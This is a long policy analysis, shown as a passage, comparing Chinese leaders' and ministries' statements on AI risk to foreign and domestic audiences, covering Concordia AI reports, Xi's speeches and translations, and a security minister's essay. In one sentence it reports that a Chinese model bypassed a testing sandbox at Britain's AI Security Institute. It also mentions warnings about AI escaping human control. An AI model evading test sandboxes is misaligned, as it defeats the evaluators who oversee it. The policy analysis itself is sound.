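| Growth still comes first | The relaxed final version of the 2023 rules on generative AI, leaders' support for DeepSeek and other developers | Domestic |
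| The government backs the association mainly to take part in global talks | The authors' inference | None |

A box on four of the association's backers has its own notes, which show the same pattern in more detail. Of the 21 notes, 11 cite Western or third-party sources, including two that cite Sheehan's 2024 article. Four cite Chinese material for foreigners, four cite domestic texts and two cite material from WAIC. Two of the domestic notes document a person's standing, one of them by citing a public letter in which Xi praised the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The other two document general principles about keeping AI controllable. The warnings of extinction all come from non-domestic sources, such as Yao's speech at WAIC in 2024 and Yi Zeng's briefing to the Security Council. The box is therefore poor evidence about what Yao and Zeng tell Chinese readers, though they may also speak about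 the risk at home.

Singer and colleagues also reprint a statement the association handed out in Paris, in English and Chinese. Both versions warn of AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. But the English version mentions countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance," while the Chinese has 人工智能发展和安全治理, "AI development and safety governance." The English also calls for early warning "thresholds," while the Chinese calls only for early warning. The differences are small and in the same direction as the one between the association's English and Chinese names. Because the founders distributed both versions at a foreign summit, the Chinese text does not prove that anyone in China read the warning.

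The paper is much less enthusiastic about the association than its title might suggest. As of June 2025, the association appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government supports it mainly to stay in international discussions. MIRI cites the paper in a note that mentions the eminent people involved, but not that the association seemed to have no role in testing Chinese models.

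Carnegie's researchers have since relied more on domestic material. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) based their argument on a new Chinese standards roadmap, in which they saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Drawing on such evidence, Sheehan (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published in July, and called the idea modest and pragmatic.

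### Concordia's domestic and international chapters

Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise and has published its *State of AI Safety in China* series since October 2023. The first edition was about 160 pages long. According to the executive summary, reproduced in a forum post titled *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia wanted to improve the limited international understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety. The series is therefore written for an international audience, though much of it describes domestic documents. The fourth edition came out in July 2026, with an interactive website.

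Each edition has separate chapters on domestic and international governance. In the second, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the two chapters give very different impressions. The international chapter covers China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution it co-sponsored with the United States and more than 100 other countries, a joint statement with France and a planned dialogue with Washington. Concordia concluded that the major powers' views on AI safety were converging. In the domestic chapter, Concordia found that top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety or security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues." Frontier AI means the most advanced models and narrower systems that could be dangerous, such as those used in bioengineering.

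The government's work report for 2024, which sets the year's priorities, included a new initiative on AI applications but did not mention AGI or large models. Yin Hejun, the science minister, wrote in a magazine under the internet regulator that "development is the greatest security," but also called for equal emphasis on development and governance. China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the preceding six months. The national science foundation had just invited its first proposals on aligning AI with human values. The program was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and only two of its six research topics concerned safety.

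The two chapters overlap somewhat. In an interview during the legislature's annual session in March 2024, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke about keeping AI under human control. Concordia uses the remark in both chapters because Wang was speaking in Beijing but about international governance. Without it, the domestic chapter's only evidence that national leaders discussed AI safety around that session would be one slide that a Beijing laboratory showed to the premier, Li Qiang, during a visit.

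By the end of the year, the domestic picture had changed. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) opens its domestic section with the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, which it describes as a national priority. It gives two reasons to take the call seriously. The official translators chose "safety," although they had used "security" in some earlier documents, and a Party study guide warned against sacrificing safety for development. The review's international section contains nothing as authoritative about what China would do at home.

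Later issues of Concordia's newsletter show slow progress on that call. *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reported that lawmakers' plans for the year did not prioritize a national AI law. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

In the 2024 edition, Concordia also excludes military AI and most work on protecting AI systems from attack, so the report can't show how much attention those subjects get compared with frontier risks. The section on expert opinion in the *2024 in Review* covers only experts who expressed concern about frontier risks, though Concordia acknowledges that others disagree. Wasil and Durgin's quotations were selected in the same way, which makes both sources a poor guide to how common a view is.

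Some of Concordia's counts are more useful than its quotations. The share of WAIC forums that dealt with AI safety and governance rose from about 8 percent in 2023 (10 of 133) to 14 percent in 2024 (15 of 107). None of the AI forums at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing, dealt with these topics in either year. Skeptics would expect this difference, since WAIC is where China hosted ministers from more than 30 countries to discuss AI governance. But it is weak evidence for their view, because the Zhongguancun Forum had only seven AI forums and also invites foreigners.

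### A shared source

Many Western reports depend on Concordia, often through one or two intermediate sources. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the first edition with other attendees at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Concordia also briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, recommended it in a newsletter on Chinese AI and later became one of Siddiqui's co-authors.

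Siddiqui and colleagues took documents from the first edition, published in 2023, and analyzed them independently. This is the safest way to use Concordia, because they did not have to adopt its interpretation of a regulation. Their study could still have missed documents that the edition left out, although the second database reduced that risk.

Wasil and Durgin also depended on Concordia's choice of sentences for the quotations they took from its website. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an English-language forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, depends on Concordia's interpretation. The essay argues that Chinese regulators bend to political pressure, and it presents the 2025 edition's account of enforcement by the internet regulator and the science ministry rather than the enforcement records.

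In at least one case, Concordia helped create the evidence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* cites a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, wrote with Concordia and published in July 2025. The framework is a real commitment by an important Chinese institution, but it does not independently confirm what Concordia reports about growing interest in safety. Concordia also hosts a safety forum at WAIC, and Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which leading scientists from many countries prepared.

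Three Western reports that agree about China may therefore amount to less than three pieces of evidence. Concordia also has an interest in the subject. It advocates cooperation with China on AI safety and operates in Beijing, where organizations have to be careful about criticizing the government. Yet it regularly publishes findings that are awkward for advocates of engagement, so it probably isn't only trying to reassure foreigners. It pointed out that China's first generative AI security standard had no concrete measures for long-term risks. In May 2026 it reported, from its own tests of frontier models, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

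### The view from the summits

The speeches and declarations in Concordia's international chapters give a different picture of Chinese policy from the domestic documents.

| Subject | At summits and other international meetings | In domestic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Li Qiang called it a red line at Davos in 2024 | Brief mentions in standards and think-tank reports, and much less discussion than in American documents |
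| Misuse | The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 warned of hackers and terrorists | Standards mostly target content that violates "core socialist values," discrimination and commercial violations |
| Development | Help for poorer countries to build up their AI capacity | National strength and economic growth |
| Remedies | Dialogue and governance centered on the UN | Registration, tests of training data and model output, and regulators' access before release |

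Someone relying on the speeches would overestimate how much attention officials gave to loss of control, at least until late 2024. TC260's 2024 document, for example, required companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable, but it included no test for deception or self-replication. If officials had been as worried about these dangers as about forbidden content, they would presumably have set some requirement, although no agreed test for them existed anywhere in 2024.

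The same reader would underestimate how much power Chinese regulators already have over AI companies. Under the 2023 rules, the developer of a public chatbot or image generator must register it and pass a safety or security assessment, which includes testing the model against a bank of questions. Regulators get access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The assessments are mostly about content, but the government can already hold back a chatbot over its political answers and could use the same procedure for dangerous capabilities. Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policy by how binding it is, from regulations down to voluntary standards. China's binding rules were about content, while its references to catastrophic risk were mostly in voluntary documents.

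Far more Chinese companies accepted domestic safety commitments than international ones, which the skeptics' hypothesis would not predict. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two more signed around the Paris summit the following February. Between the two summits, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, accepted a domestic version from an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. That version includes a pledge to advance research on frontier safety.

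AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. When the safety association reissued the domestic commitments that July, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek did not sign. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the same conference described the government's new Global AI Governance Action Plan as detailed on safety but unclear on implementation.

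## Leaders' speeches to foreigners and to the Party

Summit speeches and domestic documents may differ more because of who writes them than because of who they are for. Diplomats and regulators have different jobs, so they might stress different dangers even to the same audience. Leaders' speeches are a better test of whether the audience matters, because the same few people address both foreigners and the Party.

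### Warnings at Davos and in Shanghai

Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned a foreign audience at Davos in January 2025 that unrestrained competition over AI could become a "gray rhino," a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding also compared safety measures to a car's brakes, since a driver who doubts the brakes will not dare to accelerate. Concordia AI led its early 2025 newsletter with the warning about competition.

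The comparison with brakes is a call for caution and also an argument for speed. Xi used a similar image at WAIC in 2026, when he called AI a fine steed that should gallop fast and steadily.

Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, whose staff attended, Li acknowledged that AI's risks were drawing wide attention, called for more agreement on how to balance development and safety, and argued that humans should always control AI. Li had said much the same a year earlier. The government published only a summary, and Li's full remarks went deeper into some of these subjects.

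Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, was more specific at the same conference. He warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond humans' ability to predict or control it. He may have given the Politburo the same warning, but he had not discussed such risks in public before, and no account of the April lecture mentions them.

### What Xi told officials

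The Third Plenum's July 2024 clause on AI oversight has more authority than any of these speeches, but it doesn't name any danger, and the word it uses, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security". Xi's later remarks to officials are longer and somewhat more specific.

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI, after one in 2018. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes study sessions as two-hour meetings on topics that the general secretary considers a priority. An expert lectures, and then Xi speaks. Xinhua published a Chinese readout the next day, and its official English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), was available to foreigners within days.

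*坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, from the American think tank CSIS, presents the Chinese readout of Xi's remarks to the Politburo alongside an English translation. Xi said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI, and that it should concentrate its efforts on high-end chips and basic software. The readout contains nothing like Ding's warning against unrestrained competition, made only three months earlier. Ding spoke to foreigners about rules for the competition while Xi spoke to the Politburo about winning it, though the two positions are compatible because a government can want both.

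Xi also said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for a system of technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session disagreed about how much this meant. Scott Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI's dangers up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of Concordia AI, pointed out that the leadership had never before called the risks "unprecedented," but also that Xi didn't name a particular technology or describe a scenario. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was struck by how little the message had changed. The readout doesn't mention large language models or AGI.

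The follow-up supports the more cautious interpretation. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* links to Xi's request. The guidelines cover illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks, all of which officials already regulated, but do not mention loss of control.

Xi became more specific in two speeches ten days apart in January 2026. On January 20 he addressed provincial and ministerial officials. The published text, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (2026), which *Qiushi* printed at the end of April, has one sentence on AI's benefits and dangers. Xi said AI was changing how people produce, live, study and work, but had also brought "some latent hazards" (潜在隐患). His other example of changing conditions was China's shrinking population.

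On January 30, Xi spoke to the Politburo about future industries. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi 2026), he asked officials to prepare for new types of risk, including technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data. *Qiushi* published these remarks around the start of June, about six weeks before the WAIC keynote. Xi was discussing future industries in general, so "technology getting out of control" does not refer only to AI. It still counts against the skeptics' hypothesis, because Xi used the phrase with the Politburo and the Party's own journal printed it before he said anything similar to foreigners.

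Press accounts of the January speeches do not always match the published texts. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relied on the *South China Morning Post*, attributed "epoch-making" to the January 20 speech. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quoted the same word and added a comparison with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Qiushi*'s text of the January 20 speech contains neither. The editors may have cut the passage, or the reporters may have drawn on another text. Xi did mention the same three inventions in front of foreign guests in July.

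### One Five-Year Plan, two descriptions

The January 20 speech was mainly about the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). Xi told officials that the Central Committee had deliberately placed a modern industrial system first among the plan's strategic tasks, and that industry should become smarter, greener and more integrated. AI is central to that effort. He also warned them not to rush into new technologies all at once or abandon traditional industries.

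Xi told these officials that five-year plans are a political advantage because they let China concentrate its resources on major tasks. He wanted domestic demand to become the main driver of growth, so that China could win the "strategic initiative." At WAIC in July he told foreign guests that the same plan "provides immense opportunities for the international community," but did not mention the strategic purpose. Both descriptions could be accurate.

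Party members have to study such texts. 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a study pack for Party branches at one school of the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives more than 30 pages to the Central Committee's recommendations for the plan. It also includes the readout of a separate Politburo study session on keeping online content healthy. The Politburo treated control of information as its own subject, which may explain why Xi's remarks on AI in April 2025 did not mention it. The omission does not mean that political content was no longer a priority.

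### The keynote beside the Politburo readout

Xi's keynote of July 17, 2026, in the bilingual text *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi 2026), is long enough to compare in detail with the April 2025 readout. The percentages below are shares of the characters in each Chinese text, including punctuation. Each paragraph counts entirely toward its main subject. The keynote has about 2,050 characters without its salutations, and the six paragraphs of the readout that report Xi's remarks have 835.

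| Subject | Keynote to foreign guests, 2026 | Readout of remarks to the Politburo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Development and policy support | 17% | 33% |
| Self-reliance in technology | 0% | 15% |
| Risk | 12% | 13% |
| International cooperation | 30% | 14% |
| Culture and civilizations | 6% | 0% |
| Opening, closing and general assessment | 35% | 25% |

Risk made up a similar share of what foreigners and the Politburo heard. Excluding the general passages in the last row, it takes up 19 percent of the keynote and 17 percent of the readout. The keynote's share depends partly on one paragraph near the end, in which Xi mentions loss of control while summing up. Counting that paragraph as risk raises the share from 12 to 18 percent of the whole text. Sorting the texts by sentence would give slightly different figures, so gaps of a few points mean little.

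The speeches differ more on self-reliance and cooperation. In the keynote, Xi did not mention chips or basic software, and he devoted twice as large a share to cooperation. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, promised to bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

The dangers he named also differ.

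| Danger | Keynote, 2026 | Readout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named, with a call to keep improving measures against it | Not named, though AI should be "controllable" |
| Abuse and malicious use | Named | Not named |
| Risks in general | "Inherent and secondary" risks | "Unprecedented" risks |
| Ethical problems | Raised as a question | Implied by a call for ethical rules |
| Unequal access to AI | A possible "new historical injustice" | A global divide that China should help to close |
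| Damage to cultural diversity | Named | Not named |
| Countries stretching the idea of national security | Named | Not named |
| China's weakness in basic theory and core technology | Not named | Named |

The ranking hypothesis predicts that domestic texts will put forbidden content, political stability and dependence on American technology first. The readout fits the prediction about American technology, but neither text mentions forbidden content or political stability.

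Much of what Xi told foreigners about risk repeats what he had told the Politburo 15 months earlier. Both Chinese texts use the same phrase about monitoring, warnings and emergency response, which he had also repeated to the Politburo in January 2026. They also contain the same list of laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles, and the same goal of making AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). This fits the same-story hypothesis, which predicts that such wording will reach Chinese readers at least as early as foreigners.

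Xi did change one verb, which made the work on these rules sound more urgent at home. He told the Politburo to speed up drafting and improving them (加紧制定完善), but he told foreigners that China was continuously improving them (不断完善).

Xi's admission of shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies is easy to miss in English. It appears in the Chinese readout, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, on the Zhejiang Department of Transport's website, and in the CSIS translation. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) lacks it but keeps the next sentence, in which Xi urges the Party to face the gap.

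### The keynote in Chinese and English

The official English version of the keynote contains every danger that the Chinese version does, including loss of control. The differences are in emphasis.

| Chinese text | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | Gives equal weight to development and *anquan* | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | *Anquan*, reliable and controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |
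| 越是一日千里……防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| 源源不断贡献中国方案 | Steadily contributes Chinese solutions | "contributing steadily to the global AI governance" |

The most important difference is in the first row. In the Chinese version, safety and development count equally, which is the Party's usual formula. An English reader would learn that China greatly emphasizes safety and security, but not that Xi gave development the same weight. In the second row, the English version translates *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and omits "reliable."

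The English translation does not always sound more concerned about danger than the Chinese. The Chinese sentence on loss of control calls for faster precautions as AI advances faster. The English mentions AI's "staggering speed" but omits this link. It also replaces "Chinese solutions" with just a contribution, which may be easier for foreign governments to accept.

These changes fit the Party's practice of adjusting its language for foreigners. They fall well short of two separate stories.

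### How the keynote reached Chinese readers

The day after the speech, the Overseas Edition of *People's Daily* (2026) printed the text on its second page, including Xi's opening greeting to his guests. That edition is mainly for Chinese readers abroad, so it is weaker evidence of what Party members in China read than the domestic edition would be. But *People's Daily* was willing to publish Xi's words to foreigners in Chinese, at length and under its own name.

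News features were more selective. A Xinhua (2026) feature, which a newspaper on the National Bureau of Statistics' website ran on July 22, opens by quoting Xi's wish to guide AI with "human wisdom and international consensus." The opening leaves out the line about loss of control, which comes directly before this one in the keynote. The first subheading calls AI a new engine of world economic growth. State television also took its theme from the more hopeful parts of the speech. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) introduced it as Xi's thinking on the immense opportunities and governance challenges that AI brings.

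A Chinese reader could easily have come away remembering growth, cooperation and good intentions. But foreign coverage did not necessarily start with danger either. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, led with cooperation and China's challenge to American dominance.

### How specialists interpreted the speech

Two visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) came away with very different impressions. One of them, Paul Triolo, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues 2026), an Asia Society collection, that Xi's reference to AI safety was groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's comments on safety could have been the researcher's own. Triolo thinks outsiders should now take China's safety researchers seriously, and he describes a growing network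 of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that test advanced models.

Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. AI laboratories largely did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI, and treated safety as compliance with government rules. Graylin therefore expects foreign proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and sees better prospects for joint work against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

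Both could be right, because Triolo relies mostly on the speech and on new institutions, while Graylin relies on conversations about what companies and regulators do. Graylin's evidence is limited because it comes from unnamed contacts on a single trip, but it is more direct evidence of how laboratories behave than even a senior leader's speech.

The contributors to DigiChina's forum on the keynote were also divided. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thought it was Xi's first known AI-specific mention of loss of control. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks could mean that he worries about flaws in how models are built. But Arcesati was not sure that he shares the concerns of Western safety researchers. An essay in *Qiushi* the day before had defined human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in a world full of AI, which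 could be lost even if no AI system resisted its operators.

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place. Leaders used to mention it near the end of their remarks, if at all. Lu connects the change to China's progress in AI. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced systems as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to address other countries' worries if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

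Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expects the speech to lead to stricter rules at home, probably with more testing before companies release their models. Others see safety as a smaller part of the speech. Kristy Loke, who wrote for the Asia Society collection, sees openness as central to all four of Xi's main points. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that Xi was speaking to developing countries, not Washington. The space Xi gave to cooperation supports both readings. If Costigan is right, Americans who search the speech for signals about loss of control may be reading lines meant mainly for others.

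### Audience or date

The keynote and the readout differ in date as well as audience. At the time of the readout, in April 2025, Chinese leaders were still reacting to the success of DeepSeek's models. By the keynote in July 2026, Chinese models were much more capable, and the theme of WAIC was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A fairer comparison would use one text addressed to foreigners and one addressed to the Party from each year.

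| | To the Party and Chinese specialists | To foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Xi in April: unprecedented risks, a need for Chinese chips, no mention of loss of control | Li in July: humans should always control AI. Xi in the autumn: AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| 2026 | Xi in January: technology could get out of control. Xi on July 8: AI is a double-edged sword, and China needs self-reliance | Xi on July 17: humans must always control AI, with measures to forestall loss of control and no mention of self-reliance |

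Xi's speech of July 8, 2026, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, is the most useful control because he gave it only nine days before the keynote. About 4,300 people attended in Beijing, mostly Chinese officials and scientists, with some foreign members of the national academies. Xi called for faster progress toward self-reliance in science and technology and listed AI first among the frontier fields for major national projects. AI hardly advanced in those nine days, so the audience or the occasion must explain why the keynote didn't mention self-reliance.

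Xi also seems to raise risk later when he speaks to his own officials. In the keynote, risk was the second of four points. On July 8, ethics and safety were the last of six points. They came in the fifth of six paragraphs in the April 2025 readout, and in the last of five points in his January 2026 remarks on future industries. Lu's observation about prominence is therefore correct for the keynote but does not apply to Xi's remarks to officials.

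Xi also gave domestic and foreign audiences different reasons for taking part in global governance. He told the scientists that China should publicize its proposals widely and gain more influence over international rules. In Shanghai he spoke of true multilateralism and an important role for the UN. A government can want both, and most probably do, but governments rarely tell foreign audiences that they want more influence.

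Other differences have more to do with when a speech was given than with who heard it. In January 2026 Xi told officials that AI's hazards were "latent," and in July he told scientists that its double-edged effects were "increasingly apparent" (日益显现). Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong." The wording of two speeches is weak evidence that Xi changed his mind, but both were mainly for Chinese listeners, so a change to a foreign audience does not explain the difference.

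Some phrases appear in speeches to both audiences. The April 2025 readout includes Xi's wish for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, and he repeated it that autumn to leaders at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

A readout can also omit parts of what a leader said. Xi may have told the Politburo in April 2025 about dangers that Xinhua left out, so the lack of any mention of loss of control in the readout is weak evidence that he was not yet concerned about it.

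Loss of control is the hardest topic to assign to one audience. Xi mentioned technology getting out of control to the Politburo in January 2026, so he did not invent the warning for foreigners. But he was speaking about future industries in general, and he left the subject out on July 8, even though he devoted a full point to ethics and safety. His first known warning about losing control of AI in particular came in a speech to foreign guests that he knew Chinese readers would also see.

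## Foreign ministry texts and the state security minister's essays

Xi speaks for the whole state, but ministries have narrower jobs. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's positions to other governments. The Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence and counterintelligence and guards "political security," which in practice means the Party's hold on power. If officials say different things about AI to foreigners than to each other, the difference should be especially large between what these two ministries say.

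### What diplomats have warned about

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 that people must be able to press the "stop button" at critical moments. He also warned about terrorists who might misuse AI and rich countries that form exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and it has been the basis of Chinese diplomacy on AI since. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at WAIC in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading and using AI, and one is devoted to safety.

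| Text | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun at the Security Council, July 2023 | Loss of human control, machines that kill on their own, terrorism, technology blockades | Warning and response systems, testing throughout a system's life, a central role for the UN |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Risks that are hard to foresee, loss of human control, terrorism and organized crime, manipulation of public opinion, discrimination, exclusive blocs | Testing and rules graded by risk, an equal voice for developing countries, a UN institution for AI |
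| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Misuse, weak data protection, energy use, unequal access | Shared information about threats, safety research, common standards, help with infrastructure and training |
| Sun Xiaobo at a UN meeting, August 2026 | None in Reuters's brief account | A broader Chinese law on AI |

Almost everything in the middle column could happen to any country. The diplomats do not mention the Party or name a foreign company or model. But one clause of the Initiative comes close to the security ministry's main concern. In the Chinese text, China opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social system" (社会制度) and social order. For Chinese officials, the social system is socialism under the Party's leadership. The clause therefore covers foreign propaganda against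 the Party, though it presents the problem as one of sovereignty, which many other governments also care about.

The Initiative also circulated within China from the start. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI, posted the Chinese text on its WeChat account, and Xi'an Jiaotong University reposted it on its cybersecurity website.

China's more recent UN statements on civilian AI focus less on danger. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

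China's strongest disagreement with the United States at the UN is over who should govern AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts, two of them Chinese, to a scientific panel on AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the United States called the panel "a significant overreach," while China still wants the UN to be the main forum. The newsletter describes both Chinese members as focused on applying AI, building capacity and designing institutions, so China is taking part in the UN's work on AI risk through people who aren't known mainly for warning about it.

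### Chen Yixin's six risks

On September 13, 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. Its main readers are officials and specialists, but it spread quickly. Caixin, a Chinese business news organization, ran the opening that evening, and a finance website gave investors the passage on risks the next day. Chen listed six, in this order:

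1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumors and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
2. **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and exploit them. Chen presents two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of the change.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spies use AI to collect Chinese data, and careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
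4. **Monopoly.** "Relevant countries" cite national security to justify sanctions lists, technology controls and closed-source ecosystems, in which companies keep their models to themselves.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can worsen prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and laws lag behind.
6. **War.** Whoever has the better algorithms holds the initiative on the battlefield. Chen's example is the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

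Chen puts political security first, as the ranking hypothesis predicts for a domestic text, but the doctrine he writes under weakens this as evidence for the hypothesis. He says that officials must follow the "holistic approach to national security," Xi's doctrine since 2014, which makes political security the foundation of every other kind. A minister following it would probably put political security first in an essay about food or energy as well. Chen also explains how AI in particular could threaten political security. More than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and rumors that once needed many writers now take little effort to produce in bulk.

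Chen's six risks do not include loss of control. In most of Chen's examples, people or governments cause the harm, and usually they are foreign. The passage on AI agents also follows this pattern. Chen warns that outsiders could take over a user's device through "lobster," the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in early 2026. Chen does not warn there that the agent itself might act against its user's wishes. The fifth risk is closest to AI going wrong by itself, but it is about bias and accountability.

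Chen could have cited a recent example of an AI system evading its controls. Reuters reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The six passages mention two American models but no Chinese ones.

Chen's remedies are mostly domestic. He asked for stricter security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on AI laws. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software. Much of this repeats what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025. Some of it would give the security agencies a larger role in AI policy, so the essay may partly be a bid for influence.

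In the translation by Cowhig (2026), an American who blogs English versions of Chinese texts, Chen's essay begins with eight points of guidance from Xi before turning to the six risks. The first point is that AI is a strategic industry, and the second includes self-reliance and the state's power to mobilize resources.

Foreign journalists emphasized different parts of the essay. Stan (2026) led *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* with the American models and called the essay a rare official article. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) put the first risk on the essay's list in its headline. Both choices are fair, but neither headline alone shows the balance of risks on the list.

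### The 2025 essay and other articles in *Qiushi*

Chen had written about AI before. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* describes an essay he published on April 15, 2025, China's National Security Education Day. It ran in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, which outranks the regulator's magazine. But it covered national security as a whole, including terrorism, espionage and Taiwan, and only one paragraph was about AI.

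In that paragraph Chen called AI's growth "explosive." He said that advanced countries were maliciously blocking latecomers, that the technology could reshape civilization and the balance of power, and that China needed better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable." In 2026 the complaint about blocking became the fourth risk, and specific threats, with named models and kinds of leak, replaced the vague remarks about civilization.

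Concordia thought the 2025 essay suggested concern about loss of control, because Chen repeated the slogan about "controllable" technology. The slogan was always weak evidence, since Chinese officials have long used "controllable" for technology that foreigners can't cut off or tamper with. It is weaker now, because Chen listed six risks in the 2026 essay and did not include loss of control.

In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal run by *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. Chen's list of September 2026 leaves out those risks, though it does include automated cyberattacks, which also concern Lu.

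Three other *Qiushi* texts relate to AI risk: Xi's two speeches of January 2026 and the essay on human judgment that appeared the day before the 2026 keynote. Analysts noticed these four texts because of who wrote them or when they appeared, so the texts don't show how often *Qiushi* discusses AI risk.

The four texts show that the Party's most authoritative journal will publish discussion of loss of control, at least in Xi's words. In three of them, though, AI risk is a small part of an article about something else. Xi's January remark about technology getting out of control would be better evidence for an engagement-oriented report than a summit speech, even though the remark was not only about AI.

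### The lists side by side

The comparison below sets the three diplomatic texts of 2023 and 2025 against Chen's essay of 2026.

| Danger or complaint | Diplomats | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda against the Party's rule | Only as interference in any country's politics and social system | First of the six, as a direct threat to China |
| Closed foreign models | No | Yes, with two American models named under cyberattacks |
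| Chinese users leaking data to foreign AI products | Only as data protection in general | Yes |
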